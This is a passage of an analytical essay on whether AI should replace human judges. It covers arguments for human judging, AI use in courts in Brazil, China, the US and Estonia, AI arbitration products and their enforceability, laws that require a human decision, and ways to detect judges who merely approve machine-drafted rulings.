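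Better machines would ease some of these worries. A machine that writes clearly could explain its ruling as often as the tenant asked, which few judges have time to do, and its operators could retrain it as tenancies changed. Whether people would trust it is less certain. Sumption predicts, according to Scottish Legal News, that people will accept defeat less readily from a machine than from a person, and the fairness gap in survey experiments supports him for now. But in an unpublished study cited by Crootof, Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman found that automation made decisions seem less legitimate, and that either human oversight or notifying people removed that effect. If notice is enough, overcoming distrust does not require a human in every case. It may not be enough in court, where people can lose their homes or their liberty.

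Alienation might get worse as machines improve, because people would have less reason to take part. Alexis de Tocqueville, who studied American juries in the 1830s, was unsure whether they helped the parties but certain that they educated the jurors. If machines judge better, though, keeping juries to educate citizens means that some litigants will lose cases they should have won, which is hard to justify to them. Citizens could learn much of the same by sitting on panels that examine the machine's past rulings and recommend changes to the law, without affecting the outcome of anyone's case.

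### Pasquale's rule of persons

Pasquale's 2019 article "A Rule of Persons, Not Machines" plays in its title on the old ideal of a government of laws and not of men. Crootof cites the article as a warning against letting AI replace human decision-makers. Lat reports Pasquale's more recent view that replacing human judgment is tempting but raises more worries the more closely one examines it.

People would still rule through Judge.AI, and there would be fewer of them, even though it seems to fulfil the old ideal of applying the law without regard to a judge's mood or politics. Thousands of judges now interpret the law, so a government that wants a particular result has to persuade, appoint or threaten many of them. With one AI judge, it would need to influence only the team that maintains it.

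Kieffaber accepts that whoever builds and maintains the machine could gain dangerous power, but he argues that language models are very hard to control. He relies on an opinion by Kevin Newsom, a US appeal judge, who doubted that anyone could secretly corrupt the hundreds of billions of words used to train one. Newsom was considering outsiders who tamper with the training text, whereas the developer could control the finished model much more easily by training it further or changing its instructions. Kieffaber's proposal would therefore need the new checks and balances he also suggests for "ambitious IT departments".

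Concern about concentrated power is most serious where the state is a party, as in prosecutions, election disputes and claims against the police. It does not require a human judge in every case, since control over minor disputes, such as who pays for a carpet stain, is unlikely to help anyone seize control of a country. A country could also reduce the danger by using several AI judges from rival developers, though all of them might depend on the same government for permission to operate.

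### Is there a right to a human decision?

For some of these reasons, keeping human judges would benefit society whether or not the litigant cared about them. A right to a human decision would go further, because the tenant could insist on a human judge even if everyone else preferred the machine. The University of Chicago law professor Aziz Huq considered such a right in 2020. According to Cox, he rejected a general right to a purely human decision and instead proposed a right to a well-calibrated machine decision that respects due process, privacy and equality. He thought the important issue was when and how people should take part.

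Cox calls the reasoning behind such proposals the Better Decision Argument. Its supporters take each principle that seems to favour human judges and point out that humans violate it too. Human judges can be biased, treat people without dignity and hide their real reasons. Supporters conclude that litigants are entitled to a better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it. The argument works well against objections about bias and secrecy, but it is less effective against the objection about role reversal, because a better decision would not make the judge and the defendant equals.

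Cox thinks both sides have overlooked what she calls normative uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what one ought to do that more facts do not remove. A self-driving car might calculate exactly whom it would hit if it swerved, and its designers could still be unsure whether it should swerve. In *The Uncertain Judge*, Cox (2023) describes a judge who knows all the facts, the law and the theories of judging, but does not know which theory is right.

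This undermines a popular argument for human judges, that they can explain their decisions and machines cannot. According to Cox, people want an explanation that matches how the judge actually reached the result. She argues that even honest judges will often fail to give one if they respond rationally to their uncertainty.

Some invented numbers show how this could happen in the dispute over whether a text message is "written". The judge thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that she should follow the statute's literal words, which slightly favour the tenant, and a 40 per cent chance that she should follow its purpose. On the purpose theory, the landlord gave clear notice in good time, and penalising him would be a serious injustice. Suppose a wrong ruling does 1 point of harm if the literal theory is right and 5 points if the purpose theory is right. Ruling for the tenant then has an expected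 harm of 0.4 × 5 = 2 points, and ruling for the landlord 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 points. So she rules for the landlord, although she believes that the theory favouring the tenant is probably correct. Her published opinion will most likely argue from the statute's purpose and leave out the calculation.

Cox uses the same point to argue against machine judges. Supporters of the Better Decision Argument assume that people know what "better" means or can simply pick a goal and build it in. A machine built to follow only the likelier theory would rule for the tenant every time, ignoring how much worse one mistake would be than the other. It could also miss a safe choice. Suppose penalties of $500 and $800 are equally good under the literal theory, but $500 is better under the purpose theory. Somebody unsure which theory is right should choose $500, since it is at least as good as $800 under both, but a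 machine built only on the literal theory might pick $800.

Developers could avoid both mistakes by giving the machine both theories and the odds that each is right. A language model can already argue from text or from purpose, and Cox claims only that fixed objectives can prevent a machine from taking uncertainty into account. Somebody would still have to choose the odds, and nobody knows the right ones. Human judges' guesses differ, whereas a single machine would repeat one mistaken guess in every deposit case.

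Cox's argument also limits when we can assume that a machine could judge better than a human. We can say what it means for a machine to be better at applying a 30-day deadline. But in the case of the conjoined twins, where surgeons could save one child only by ending the other's life, people who agree on all the facts may still not know what a better decision would be. They would then have no way to recognise a machine's decision as better than a human judge's.

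### How much human judging each reason would keep

Few of these reasons, even if sound, would justify keeping a human judge in every courtroom. Role reversal comes closest, because it concerns the judge's standing rather than the quality of the ruling. The others support having a human judge in certain cases, or one people can turn to afterwards.

| Reason for keeping humans | Where it calls for a human | Floor it implies |
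|---|---|---|
| Judge and judged could change places | Every case, if it matters in itself; otherwise mainly criminal trials | From all cases down to a small share |
| A person should pronounce a grave condemnation | Serious criminal sentences | A small share that rises and falls with serious crime |
| Juries can refuse to convict | Criminal trials in which the defendant wants a jury | The share of cases that go to a jury |
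| Many judges are harder to control than one machine | Cases in which the state is a party | A modest share, with enough judges to stay independent |
| Nobody knows what a better decision would be | Cases in which the standards themselves conflict | A small share, including some cases about little money |
| Mercy | A board or official who can reduce sentences | No trials, but some reviews |
| Trust and being heard | An appeal or hearing for those who ask | Whatever share of people ask |
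| Someone must answer for mistakes | A named official or company | None |

The middle of the table is the hardest to turn into law, because "grave" could mean several things. Tech Policy Press' *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?* argues that the values involved and the structure of a choice matter more than the size of the stakes in deciding whether to delegate it to AI. A $50 million contract claim may depend entirely on whether a payment arrived by Friday. A dispute between separated parents over a child's religious schooling may involve almost no money and still leave a thoughtful judge unsure what to do. A legislature that reserved human judges for cases involving large sums would wrongly send the contract claim to a human and the schooling dispute to a machine.

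A right to appeal to a human judge is easier to define, but it guarantees much less human judging. Suppose a country with a million cases a year reserves 3 per cent for human judges and lets anyone appeal to a human in the rest. If 2 per cent of the other 970,000 cases lead to an appeal, humans decide 30,000 cases at first instance and 19,400 on appeal, or 4.9 per cent of the total. If appeals then halve every year because people come to trust the machine, the human share falls towards 3 per cent. Without the reserved cases, it would fall towards zero, even though everyone kept the right to appeal.

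The tenant can reasonably waive a human hearing that exists for her own benefit, especially if a machine ruling would get her deposit back by the weekend. But juries and independent judges also protect people outside the courtroom, so a defendant's preference for a quick machine verdict should not be enough to dispense with them. US federal courts have a similar rule, which lets a defendant give up a jury only if the prosecution and the judge both consent.

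## Where decisions have been automated and where the law requires a human judge

Most of the reasons for keeping human judges would require people to decide only a small share of cases, but in real courts they still decide far more than that. By late 2026 no national court system openly let an AI rule on contested cases by itself, and even the heaviest users of AI formally kept a human in charge of each ruling. Machines have come closest to replacing people outside the ordinary courtroom, in offices that process unpaid debts, in private arbitration and on social media.

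### Courts in Brazil, China and the United States

Brazil has more reason than most countries to automate. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) reports that Brazil's 91 courts had about 83.8 million active cases in 2023, and that only about 12 per cent of cases settle. The average judge closes more than 2,000 cases a year, or about 8.6 final rulings every working day. That leaves less than an hour for each ruling, even before subtracting time for hearings and procedural orders.

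Brazilian courts have responded by building their own tools. In Rio de Janeiro's state court, a judge can ask a system called ASSIS to draft a decision from the case file and earlier rulings. The Superior Court of Justice, the highest court for non-constitutional matters, uses Logos to help draft rulings. It also uses an older program, Athos, to group appeals that raise the same legal question, so that the judges can settle them all with one precedent. By mid-2021, more than 350,000 cases had ended in the lower courts through settlement, withdrawal or a decision not to appeal. Ferrari and colleagues attribute this partly to Athos. D'Amato expected a similar effect from his computer, with each human ruling settling many later disputes.

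Ferrari, a Brazilian federal judge, helped draft Brazil's current rules on AI in the courts, which the National Council of Justice issued in March 2025 as Resolution 615. Judges may use AI to summarise documents, transcribe hearings and help with drafting. They may not ask it what they should decide or rely solely on its output, and the reasoning must be human in substance as well as in form. Officially, people still decide every case in Brazil, although they perform fewer of the steps.

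China's courts have automated more, but it is harder to establish how much. Since 1978 the number of cases has grown about thirtyfold while the number of judges has only tripled, so each judge has roughly ten times as many cases. Under a national programme that began in 2015, judges can upload a complaint and have software find similar cases, suggest an outcome, calculate the expected sentence and draft the judgment. In Hangzhou, a system called Xiao Zhi 3.0 reportedly helped complete one case in under 30 minutes.

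Some accounts describe AI doing more than assisting judges. Ferrari and colleagues cite Hadar Jabotinsky and Michal Lavi for the claims that a "robojudge" can decide e-commerce, product liability and copyright disputes, and that human judges who disagree with the AI must sometimes explain why in writing. But a judge who can disagree is still reviewing the result, and Ferrari and her colleagues conclude that China still requires human oversight of critical functions. In December 2022 the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion barring AI from deciding cases in place of judges, however advanced the technology becomes.

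Chinese judges may nevertheless have good reason to follow an AI system's recommendations. In 2024 the Supreme People's Court introduced FaXin, a national legal model with a database of 320 million entries. Ernest Lim and Ilya Akdemir report that the system alerts supervisors when a judge's decision differs from its recommendation, and that its records count towards the judge's performance review. On this account, judges formally decide every case but could determine far fewer of the outcomes. Other Chinese systems have had less influence than their publicity suggests. Studies of System 206, an assistant for criminal cases in Shanghai, found that courts used it mainly in simple, high-volume cases and that the benefits were uneven.

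The United States has no central body that could introduce one system across its 94 federal trial districts and some 15,000 to 17,000 state and municipal courts. More than 50 courts are testing AI tools for research, document review and case management. One project in Los Angeles may increase the scrutiny of cases. When a defendant does not respond to a claim, the court can enter a default judgment for the other side, often after only a brief check. Researchers at Stanford are working with the court to develop a tool that finds default judgments the law does not justify, for example because a landlord miscalculated the damages. Early results suggest that it may detect errors in up to 10 per cent of cases, compared with 1 per cent for human review.

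In the United States, a policy that New York's courts announced in October 2025 forbids judges to use AI for the decision-making they are ethically obliged to do themselves. West Virginia's judicial commission allows judges to use AI for research but not to decide the outcome of a case.

### The Estonian "robot judge"

People who think AI judges already exist often point to Estonia. In March 2019 *Wired* reported that the justice ministry had asked Ott Velsberg, the country's chief data officer, to design a robot judge for small claims. The World Economic Forum's *Estonia is building a 'robot judge' to help clear a legal backlog* (2019) repeated the story and added that a human judge could revise the decisions.

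In *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022), the Estonian Ministry of Justice called the Wired article misleading and denied that the country's public sector had ever had such a project "or even an ambition". *Robot judge*, by the Estonian law firm Ellex, also reports that the country has no AI judges in use.

The ministry did plan to automate payment orders, a quick procedure for collecting debts that the debtor does not contest. About half of Estonia's civil cases go through the one court department that handles these orders. Court officials rather than judges do this work, and their software already generates the documents, which need no signature. If software took over the rest, people would handle about half as many civil cases, but judges would have almost as much work as before.

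Germany has had automated payment orders for decades. Its Code of Civil Procedure allows courts to process applications by machine, and the court does not check whether the debt exists. A debtor who objects can have the claim heard in ordinary proceedings. Under a procedure like this, the tenant could obtain an order for her $1,500 without any judge reading her claim. She could enforce it if the landlord did nothing, but if he objected because of the carpet stain, a judge would have to decide who was right. The machine can work without human judgment because it handles only claims that nobody has disputed.

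### Arbitration with a human at the end

Private arbitration is the easiest place to replace human judges altogether. In arbitration, the parties agree to let someone outside the courts decide their dispute, and courts will normally enforce the decision. The parties can choose a builder to decide a dispute about a roof, so they might also choose a machine.

The American Arbitration Association, a large non-profit provider, has moved cautiously in this direction. In *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), it announced that its AI arbitrator was ready for construction disputes with two parties and no witnesses. Both sides have to opt in.

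According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page, the parties submit arguments and evidence, which the AI summarises. Each side can correct the summaries before the AI analyses the main issues. A human arbitrator reviews that analysis and gives the AI feedback, and the AI then drafts an award. The human revises the draft as needed and issues the award. The parties never see the AI's analysis or draft, so they cannot tell how much the human changed. The association says a human always decides the outcome, which makes "AI arbitrator" a rather misleading name.

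Few people seem to have used it at first. According to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), it had not issued an award by March 2026, four months after its launch. The association nevertheless advertises early results in which cases finish 20 to 25 per cent faster and cost at least 35 per cent less, without giving the number of cases. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* reports a larger time saving claimed by the association, from 60–75 days to 30–45, which is a cut of 40 to 50 per cent if the ends of the ranges correspond. These savings are the provider's own figures for its product, and they don't measure whether the right side won.

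The association plans to extend the tool to other kinds of dispute, eventually including consumer and employment cases. It also offers a "resolution simulator", which shows a legal team how an arbitrator might analyse its case before anyone files a claim. If both sides used the simulator and trusted its analysis, some disputes would end without an arbitrator of any kind.

### Arbitration without a human

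In *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It* (Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren, 2025), the inventor of the imaginary Judge.AI and two founders of the start-up Fortuna Arbitration present a real product, Arbitrus.ai. They say it automates all dispute resolution and reduces the cost of an arbitration from $100,000 to a flat $10,000.

The saving depends on the size of the dispute. In the paper's example of a claim below $75,000, an efficient human arbitrator works 21 hours at $500 an hour and charges $10,500. A flat fee of $10,000 would save only $500, although a footnote contains a promise to do the job for half the human's price.

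In the vendor's own test of Arbitrus.ai on 100 hypothetical disputes, Gandall and colleagues reported no hallucinations, no incomplete answers and two ungrounded sources. The results suggest that the system rarely invents material, which matters given the false citations in other cases, but an opinion that cites only real cases can still reach the wrong result. Hypothetical disputes also leave out much of what makes real ones difficult, such as missing documents and parties who lie.

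According to Gandall and colleagues, Arbitrus.ai uses machine-learning models, separate from its language models, to determine who wins. If the language models then write an opinion to fit that result, the reasons the loser reads cannot have produced the decision, and Ebrahimi Afrouzi's objection to the "syntax monster" would apply almost exactly.

Even Arbitrus.ai may not have removed the human completely, since a footnote about protecting the system from hacking mentions a "final human reviewer". If that person checks only for tampering, no human judges the merits of the case. But if the reviewer can also change who wins, Arbitrus.ai is closer to the association's tool than its publicity suggests.

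Gandall and colleagues expect private AI arbitrators to outcompete public courts and gradually create what they call the "Arbitration State". They think this could happen faster than replacing a country's judges, because a contract may bind only two parties, who can try an AI arbitrator and drop it if they dislike it. If AI arbitrators mainly took small disputes that people now abandon, humans would decide a smaller share of all resolved disputes, even if judges heard as many cases as before.

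### Would a court enforce a machine's award?

An arbitrator cannot seize the loser's money, so an award is worth little if courts refuse to enforce it. In the United States, the Federal Arbitration Act requires courts to follow the parties' chosen method for appointing an arbitrator. Courts can cancel an award under the Act only on narrow grounds, such as evident partiality or an arbitrator exceeding their powers. The Act does not expressly require the arbitrator to be human.

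Gandall and colleagues think the main danger to machine arbitration is the doctrine of unconscionability, which lets courts refuse to enforce grossly unfair contract terms. They argue that an arbitration clause is unconscionable only if the arbitrator is not neutral, and that a machine cannot be partial because it owns no shares and gains nothing from repeat business. A human arbitrator knows that a company that keeps losing may hire someone else. They add that if a programmer rigged the machine to favour companies, the code would contain the proof.

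The point about repeat business is fair, but it also applies to the machine's owner, because a firm that sells automated arbitration wants companies to keep choosing it. Rigging might not leave an incriminating line of code, since developers could train a model on slanted examples and spread the bias across billions of numbers. A court would do better to test the machine by swapping the parties' roles and comparing the results than to search its code. Gandall and colleagues also acknowledge that large companies do not bargain with consumers. A tenant who finds the clause on page 14 of her lease has probably not chosen a machine in the way that two construction firms can.

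Courts have so far considered a different problem, in which the parties hired a human arbitrator and suspected him of using AI. SVAMC's *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award* describes a petition that the claimant LaPaglia filed in California in April 2025 after losing an arbitration against the games company Valve. He alleged that the arbitrator had "outsourced his adjudicative role" to AI. The 29-page award had arrived over the Christmas holidays, 15 days after the final briefs, and allegedly contained facts that were not in the record. The arbitrator had also mentioned using ChatGPT and wanting to finish before a trip. The court dismissed the petition in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction, without deciding whether such use of AI would justify vacating an award.

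A Canadian court did rule on the question four months later. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) describes *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, in which a care provider and its association claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars from a public health authority. The arbitrator dismissed the claim because the claimants had missed a 90-day deadline. Every legal source in his award was fictitious. He said afterwards that he had written the award himself and then asked a legal AI tool for supporting authorities, which he did not check. The Quebec Superior Court concluded that he had improperly delegated his authority and annulled the award.

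The court did not forbid arbitrators to use AI, and it said minor or peripheral errors might not invalidate an award, but in this case the invented sources were central to the reasoning. According to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, the court began from the parties' freedom to choose their decision-maker, which entitles them to expect that person to decide. That principle could support the use of an AI arbitrator, since if both parties had chosen a machine, a human who secretly decided the case instead would break the agreement. But the court also worried that AI might be unable to exercise discretion and might undermine public confidence in justice, and the parties' consent does not remove those concerns.

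French law is stricter. Article 1450 of the Code of Civil Procedure, in the part on domestic arbitration, allows only a natural person to act as arbitrator. The law firm Mayer Brown thinks a French court could also annul an award that a human signed but AI had decided.

An award may also have to be enforced abroad. Under the New York Convention, the treaty that governs such enforcement, a court may refuse to enforce an award if the tribunal or procedure did not match the parties' agreement. A losing party who had agreed to a machine arbitrator could hardly rely on that ground, but could still argue that enforcement would violate the country's public policy or that a machine's output is not an award at all. A machine's award is therefore most likely to be enforced in the United States, between two businesses that clearly agreed to it, and much less likely to be enforced against a consumer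 or in a country with a rule like France's.

### What happened on social media

Social media companies have automated far more decisions than any court. Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia University, studied how they controlled hate speech in *Will Artificial Intelligence Eat the Law?* (2019). Software dealt with much of the material, human reviewers handled what it could not, and senior staff considered the hardest questions. Wu predicted that courts would also become hybrids, with software doing routine work and humans deciding the hard cases. He thought people would remain better at making a procedure feel fair and at explaining a decision.

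Automation on the platforms then increased quickly. At the end of 2017, Facebook found about 24 per cent of the hate speech it acted on before any user reported it. Three years later the figure was 97 per cent. These figures measure who found the material first, not whether software or a person decided to remove it, and they exclude hate speech that nobody found. Still, no company could have employed enough people to review everything its software examined.

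Humans kept a small role at the top of Facebook's moderation system. The Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts that can overrule the company on individual posts, began taking cases in 2020. In 2022 it received nearly 1.3 million appeals and published 12 decisions, about one for every 100,000 appeals. Ordinary moderators decided many more cases, so the overall human share was higher, but the board shows how few disputes a final human court might hear if it could choose them.

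In January 2025 Meta, Facebook's parent company, announced that it would reduce automatic enforcement, limiting it mainly to illegal content and serious violations, and wait for users to report lesser ones. Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to have qualified staff supervise their decisions on users' complaints, and bars them from deciding those complaints solely by automated means.

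Wu's prediction has therefore held up well for platforms but describes courts less accurately. In his hybrid, software decides the easy cases by itself, whereas courts have mostly let AI help with cases of every kind and required a human to decide each one, except in procedures such as payment orders. A platform's mistakes also do less harm than a wrongful eviction, because it can restore a deleted post within seconds.

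### Laws that require a human judge

Many rules now reserve judicial decisions for people, but they differ in what they forbid and in how easily someone could repeal them.

The European Union's AI Act permits AI systems that assist judges, but regulates them as "high-risk". Annex III includes in this category systems meant "to assist a judicial authority in researching and interpreting facts and the law" and in applying the law to particular facts, as well as systems used similarly in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. Developers and users of high-risk systems must meet requirements on matters such as testing, record-keeping and human oversight. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest.

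The EU AI Act's clearest statement against AI judges is in recital 61, which says that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". Recitals explain the purpose of an EU law and help courts interpret it, but they do not create obligations by themselves, and no article of the Act bans AI judges outright. A government that wanted an AI judge would still have to argue that human oversight after the ruling was enough, which would probably be difficult.

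France's 1978 data protection statute, as amended, has a more direct rule. Under Article 47, no court decision that involves assessing a person's behaviour may rest on automated processing of personal data intended to evaluate aspects of their personality. This would rule out sentencing someone on the basis of a personality score, but it is less relevant to a tenancy dispute over a carpet stain. A broader part of the same article forbids decisions with legal effects that rest solely on automated processing of personal data, with exceptions that include explicit consent. A tenant who asked for a machine to decide the dispute might therefore be able to argue that the consent exception applies, an argument that would not be open to a defendant facing a personality score.

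In Colombia, the requirement for a human judge comes from the Constitutional Court. In ruling T-323 of 2024, the court reviewed a case about an autistic boy's medical costs, in which the judge had asked ChatGPT questions and included the answers in his judgment. The court found no breach of due process, because the judge had reached his decision before consulting the chatbot. But it held that AI may not replace a judge in weighing the evidence, reasoning about the case and deciding it. It also told the body that administers the courts to write guidelines, which that body adopted in December 2024. The Quebec arbitrator likewise said that he had decided first and used AI afterwards, but his award was set aside because the invented sources were the only legal authorities supporting his reasoning.

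In India, the High Court of Kerala adopted a policy in July 2025 that forbids the state's district judges from using AI to reach findings or decide orders and judgments. As in New York, the court imposed this rule on its own judges and could change it without a legislature's approval.

California's rule is much older than the debate about AI. Under Article VI of the state constitution, a person can be a judge of a court of record only after ten years as a member of the State Bar or ten years as a judge of such a court in California. The word "person" might not exclude a machine by itself, since companies can count as persons in law, but a machine cannot practise law for ten years. Temporary judges, who can serve if the parties agree, must also be members of the Bar. The constitution lets the legislature provide for other officers to perform "subordinate judicial duties". Someone might try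 to have a machine appointed as one of these officers, but it would still be subordinate to a judge.

| Rule | What it reserves for humans | Who could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| California Constitution, Article VI | The office of judge | The state's voters |
| Colombia's ruling T-323 of 2024 | Weighing evidence, reasoning and deciding | The Constitutional Court, or a constitutional amendment |
| EU AI Act, recital 61 | The final decision, as a guide to interpretation | The EU's Parliament and Council |
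| France's data protection statute, Article 47 | Court decisions that would rest on personality profiles, and most fully automated decisions | The French Parliament, within the limits of EU law |
| France's Code of Civil Procedure, Article 1450 | The role of arbitrator in domestic cases | The French government, by decree |
| Brazil's Resolution 615 | Legal reasoning and the outcome | The National Council of Justice |
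| New York and Kerala court policies | Judicial decision-making | The courts themselves |

The rules at the bottom of the table could disappear quickly. Brazil's council replaced its first resolution on AI after less than five years, although the new one kept the requirement for a human judge. Ordinary statutes take longer to change, but a government with a large backlog of cases and a parliamentary majority could do it within a year.

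Even constitutional rules vary in how hard they are to change. California's legislature can propose an amendment by a two-thirds vote of each house, and a simple majority of voters then decides. Californians have amended their constitution hundreds of times. Changing the US Constitution normally requires two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, which is why Volokh's plan for AI judges in federal courts would be hard to carry out. But the constitutional protection for federal judges does not cover everyone called a judge, such as immigration judges, who work for the Justice Department. Congress could try to replace them by statute, and the courts would then have to decide whether a hearing before a machine satisfied due process.

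Constitutional rules about who may be a judge do not normally determine who may be an arbitrator. If two California builders agree to let a machine settle their dispute, Article VI of the state constitution does not prohibit it. They would need a human judge only if the loser refused to pay.

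## When a human judge only approves what a machine decided

Most laws that reserve judging for people are easy to comply with formally. A judge can skim a machine's draft and sign it without forming an independent view, and the record will show a human decision. If every judge in a country did this, machines would in effect be deciding every case.

### How review turns into signing

A judge can end up only approving a machine's decisions without anyone planning it. Suppose the tenant's deposit claim reaches a judge together with a six-page machine-written draft that rules for the landlord. She reads the draft's assessment of the cleaner's invoice before she looks at the invoice itself. The first answer people see pulls their own answer towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

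Judges are susceptible to anchoring. Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich asked 167 US federal magistrate judges how much to award a badly injured man. Those who first had to rule on a hopeless argument that his claim was worth less than $75,000 awarded about 29 per cent less on average than the others. A machine's draft ruling may influence a judge more strongly, because it gives reasons as well as a figure.

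The machine may also have arranged the evidence. Dominguez Braswell, a US magistrate judge in Colorado, points out in *Invisible Judgments* (2026) that a ruling rests on dozens of smaller choices, such as which filing to read first and which facts deserve the most attention. An AI system can make them all in seconds and present only a polished answer. Dominguez Braswell thinks the resulting mix of the judge's biases and the system's is far more dangerous than invented citations.

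Few judges have enough time to work through the file again. Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond chatbots*, writes that she has about 930 civil cases in her California court and a third of one research attorney to help with them. A federal district judge may have roughly 350 cases and several law clerks. If each judge works 1,700 hours a year, Schwartz has less than two hours a year for each case and the federal judge has nearly five, including hearings. Schwartz also expects AI to make lawsuits and motions cheaper to produce, so judges will probably receive more of them.

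Rejecting a machine's draft ruling takes a judge longer than approving it. Suppose a judge gets 20 drafts in a day and needs ten minutes to read each. If she accepts them all, she finishes in three hours and twenty minutes. If she rejects three and spends two hours writing each replacement, she works for nine hours and twenty minutes. Software could remove most of this difference by drafting a ruling for each side. A court could also discourage disagreement further. In China, according to Lim and Akdemir, a judge who departs from the recommendation sets off an alert to supervisors.

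Judges who rarely work through a file unaided may eventually lose the ability to spot a bad draft, as Crootof noted in her warning about lock-in. Evidence from medicine suggests this can happen quickly. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found growths in 28 per cent of patients before the clinics introduced it and 22 per cent afterwards. The two groups of patients may have differed in other ways, and finding a growth is a narrower skill than judging a case.

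### Judges often ignore the advice

Research on algorithmic advice in criminal courts gives less support than one might expect to the idea that judges simply approve what a machine decided. Dyevre's review found no sign that judges rely too much on risk scores, and several studies, including the randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, found that judges often override them.

In a laboratory experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, people who saw an algorithm's advice changed their predictions in only 7 per cent of cases. Green and Chen found that advice made people's predictions more accurate, but still significantly less accurate than the algorithm's own, so people would have done better by deferring to it more.

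Virginia introduced a risk tool for sentencing in 2003. Stevenson and Doleac found that its recommendations influenced judges less over time, the opposite of a drift into approving them as a formality. But a judge who overrides the tool may make a worse decision than the tool did. Judges' departures from the recommendations were associated with longer sentences for Black defendants, even after the researchers controlled for other characteristics.

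Other evidence suggests that risk tools have some influence. A review of 22 observational studies by Viljoen and colleagues found that the odds of imprisonment were 37 per cent lower when the tools were used, which would lower an imprisonment rate of 50 per cent to 39 per cent. However, more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

Drafted rulings may be harder to ignore than risk scores, because accepting a draft saves the judge from writing the order. An older study by Ebbesen and Konečni is perhaps a closer comparison. Judges setting bail said they weighed many factors, including criminal history and local ties, but appeared to rely almost exclusively on the prosecutor's recommendation. Busy judges can evidently come to depend on a recommendation without noticing, even when no machine is involved.

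Two federal judges have also let bad drafts through. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* (2025), Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi withdrew opinions containing made-up citations. An intern had used generative AI in one case and a law clerk in the other, and neither judge caught the errors. Two cases cannot show how often this happens. But an invented citation is among the easiest mistakes to find, because anyone who looks it up will discover that the case does not exist. Checking citations would not reveal that a draft had wrongly accepted the landlord's account.

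### Why a 99 per cent approval rate proves little

A court cannot detect nominal approval just by counting how often its judges accept the machine's drafts. Suppose two judges each receive 1,000 drafts in deposit cases, and ten of each judge's drafts name the wrong winner. The careful judge studies every file and rejects those ten. The hurried judge reads only the first page and sends back ten other drafts for clumsy wording, so both judges have an approval rate of 99 per cent.

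A judge's rejection rate is more informative if we know how often the machine is wrong. Suppose a judge rejects ten of 1,000 drafts. If 50 of the drafts named the wrong winner, the judge must have approved at least 40 wrong ones. But the court would need an independent way to find those 50, and if it had one, it could simply correct them.

Planting errors is a more direct test. Court staff could alter 20 drafts so that the wrong side wins, for example by counting the landlord's 30 days from the wrong date. If a judge approved one, staff would withdraw it before it reached the parties. The careful judge might catch 18 of the errors and the hurried judge none.

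Staff could also hide the draft until the judge has decided. Suppose each judge decides 200 cases this way. The careful judge reaches the same result as the draft in 194 of them. The hurried judge, who now has to read the files, matches it in 160. She disagrees with the draft in the other 40, which suggests that in her normal work it changes the result in about a fifth of her cases.

| Measure | Careful judge | Hurried judge |
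|---|---|---|
| Drafts approved in normal work | 99% | 99% |
| Planted errors caught | 18 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Same result as the draft when deciding first | 97% | 80% |

The blind decisions do not show whether the judge or the draft was right. Only 1 per cent of the drafts in this example are wrong, so the hurried judge must have been mistaken in nearly all of those 40 cases. Her litigants are better off when she signs without thinking, because nominal approval can produce more accurate rulings than a poor judge would reach alone. A court concerned only with accuracy might have little reason to stop it. But the ten wrong drafts also go out under her name, and she adds nothing that would justify her salary.

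A judge who changes her mind after seeing a draft may have learned something from it, such as a clause in the lease that she had overlooked. Researchers could separate learning from deference by combining the two tests, so that some of the drafts she sees after deciding are wrong. She is weighing the reasons if she switches to good drafts and resists bad ones, and deferring if she switches to both equally often.

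### The Nevada judge accused of letting AI decide

A litigant who suspects nominal approval has no access to tests like these. T. Matthew Phillips, a California lawyer representing himself in a Nevada family court, tried to infer nominal approval from a single order. Yona recounts in *No Can Sue* that Judge Mari Parlade denied five of his motions together because they lacked a phrase that local rules required. Phillips said the phrase was there, but not in capital letters. He argued that an AI system must have missed it and that Parlade could not have checked.

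This is weak evidence, because a clerk who applied the rule too literally, or searched the document for the phrase in capitals, could have made the same mistake. The U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada's *Order to Show Cause* (2025) also records that this was at least Phillips's tenth federal case arising from complaints about state courts, and that he had won none.

Phillips sued Parlade for handing the whole decision to AI "without any discretionary human thought". Judges in the United States are immune from lawsuits over their judicial acts, even malicious ones. Phillips argued that a ruling made entirely by AI was not a judicial act, and that Parlade had acted without any jurisdiction.

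On 12 August 2026, federal judge Gloria Navarro rejected both arguments and dismissed *Phillips v. Parlade*. Berman (2026) quotes her reasoning in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge’s Decision Was “Wholly” Made*. To decide whether judicial immunity applies, courts ask whether the act is a normal function of a judge, whether it happened in the judge's chambers, and whether the dispute centred on a case before the judge and arose from dealing with the judge in her official role. Navarro wrote that "issuing a judicial ruling is clearly a normal judicial function", so it made no difference how Parlade had reached the ruling.

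Navarro decided only that Phillips could not sue Parlade for allegedly using AI. She did not decide whether Parlade had used it or whether a judge may let AI decide a case, and Berman notes that nothing in the decision supports the accusation. Barring the suit makes sense, because otherwise any losing party could allege that a machine had written the ruling and demand to question the judge about her working methods.

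Phillips could still challenge the order itself in the state's higher courts. But appeals courts usually check whether a ruling was legally correct, so they would normally uphold a correct ruling even if the judge never read it. Lawsuits and appeals therefore miss most cases in which a judge approves a decision without reviewing it.

### When a score counts as the decision

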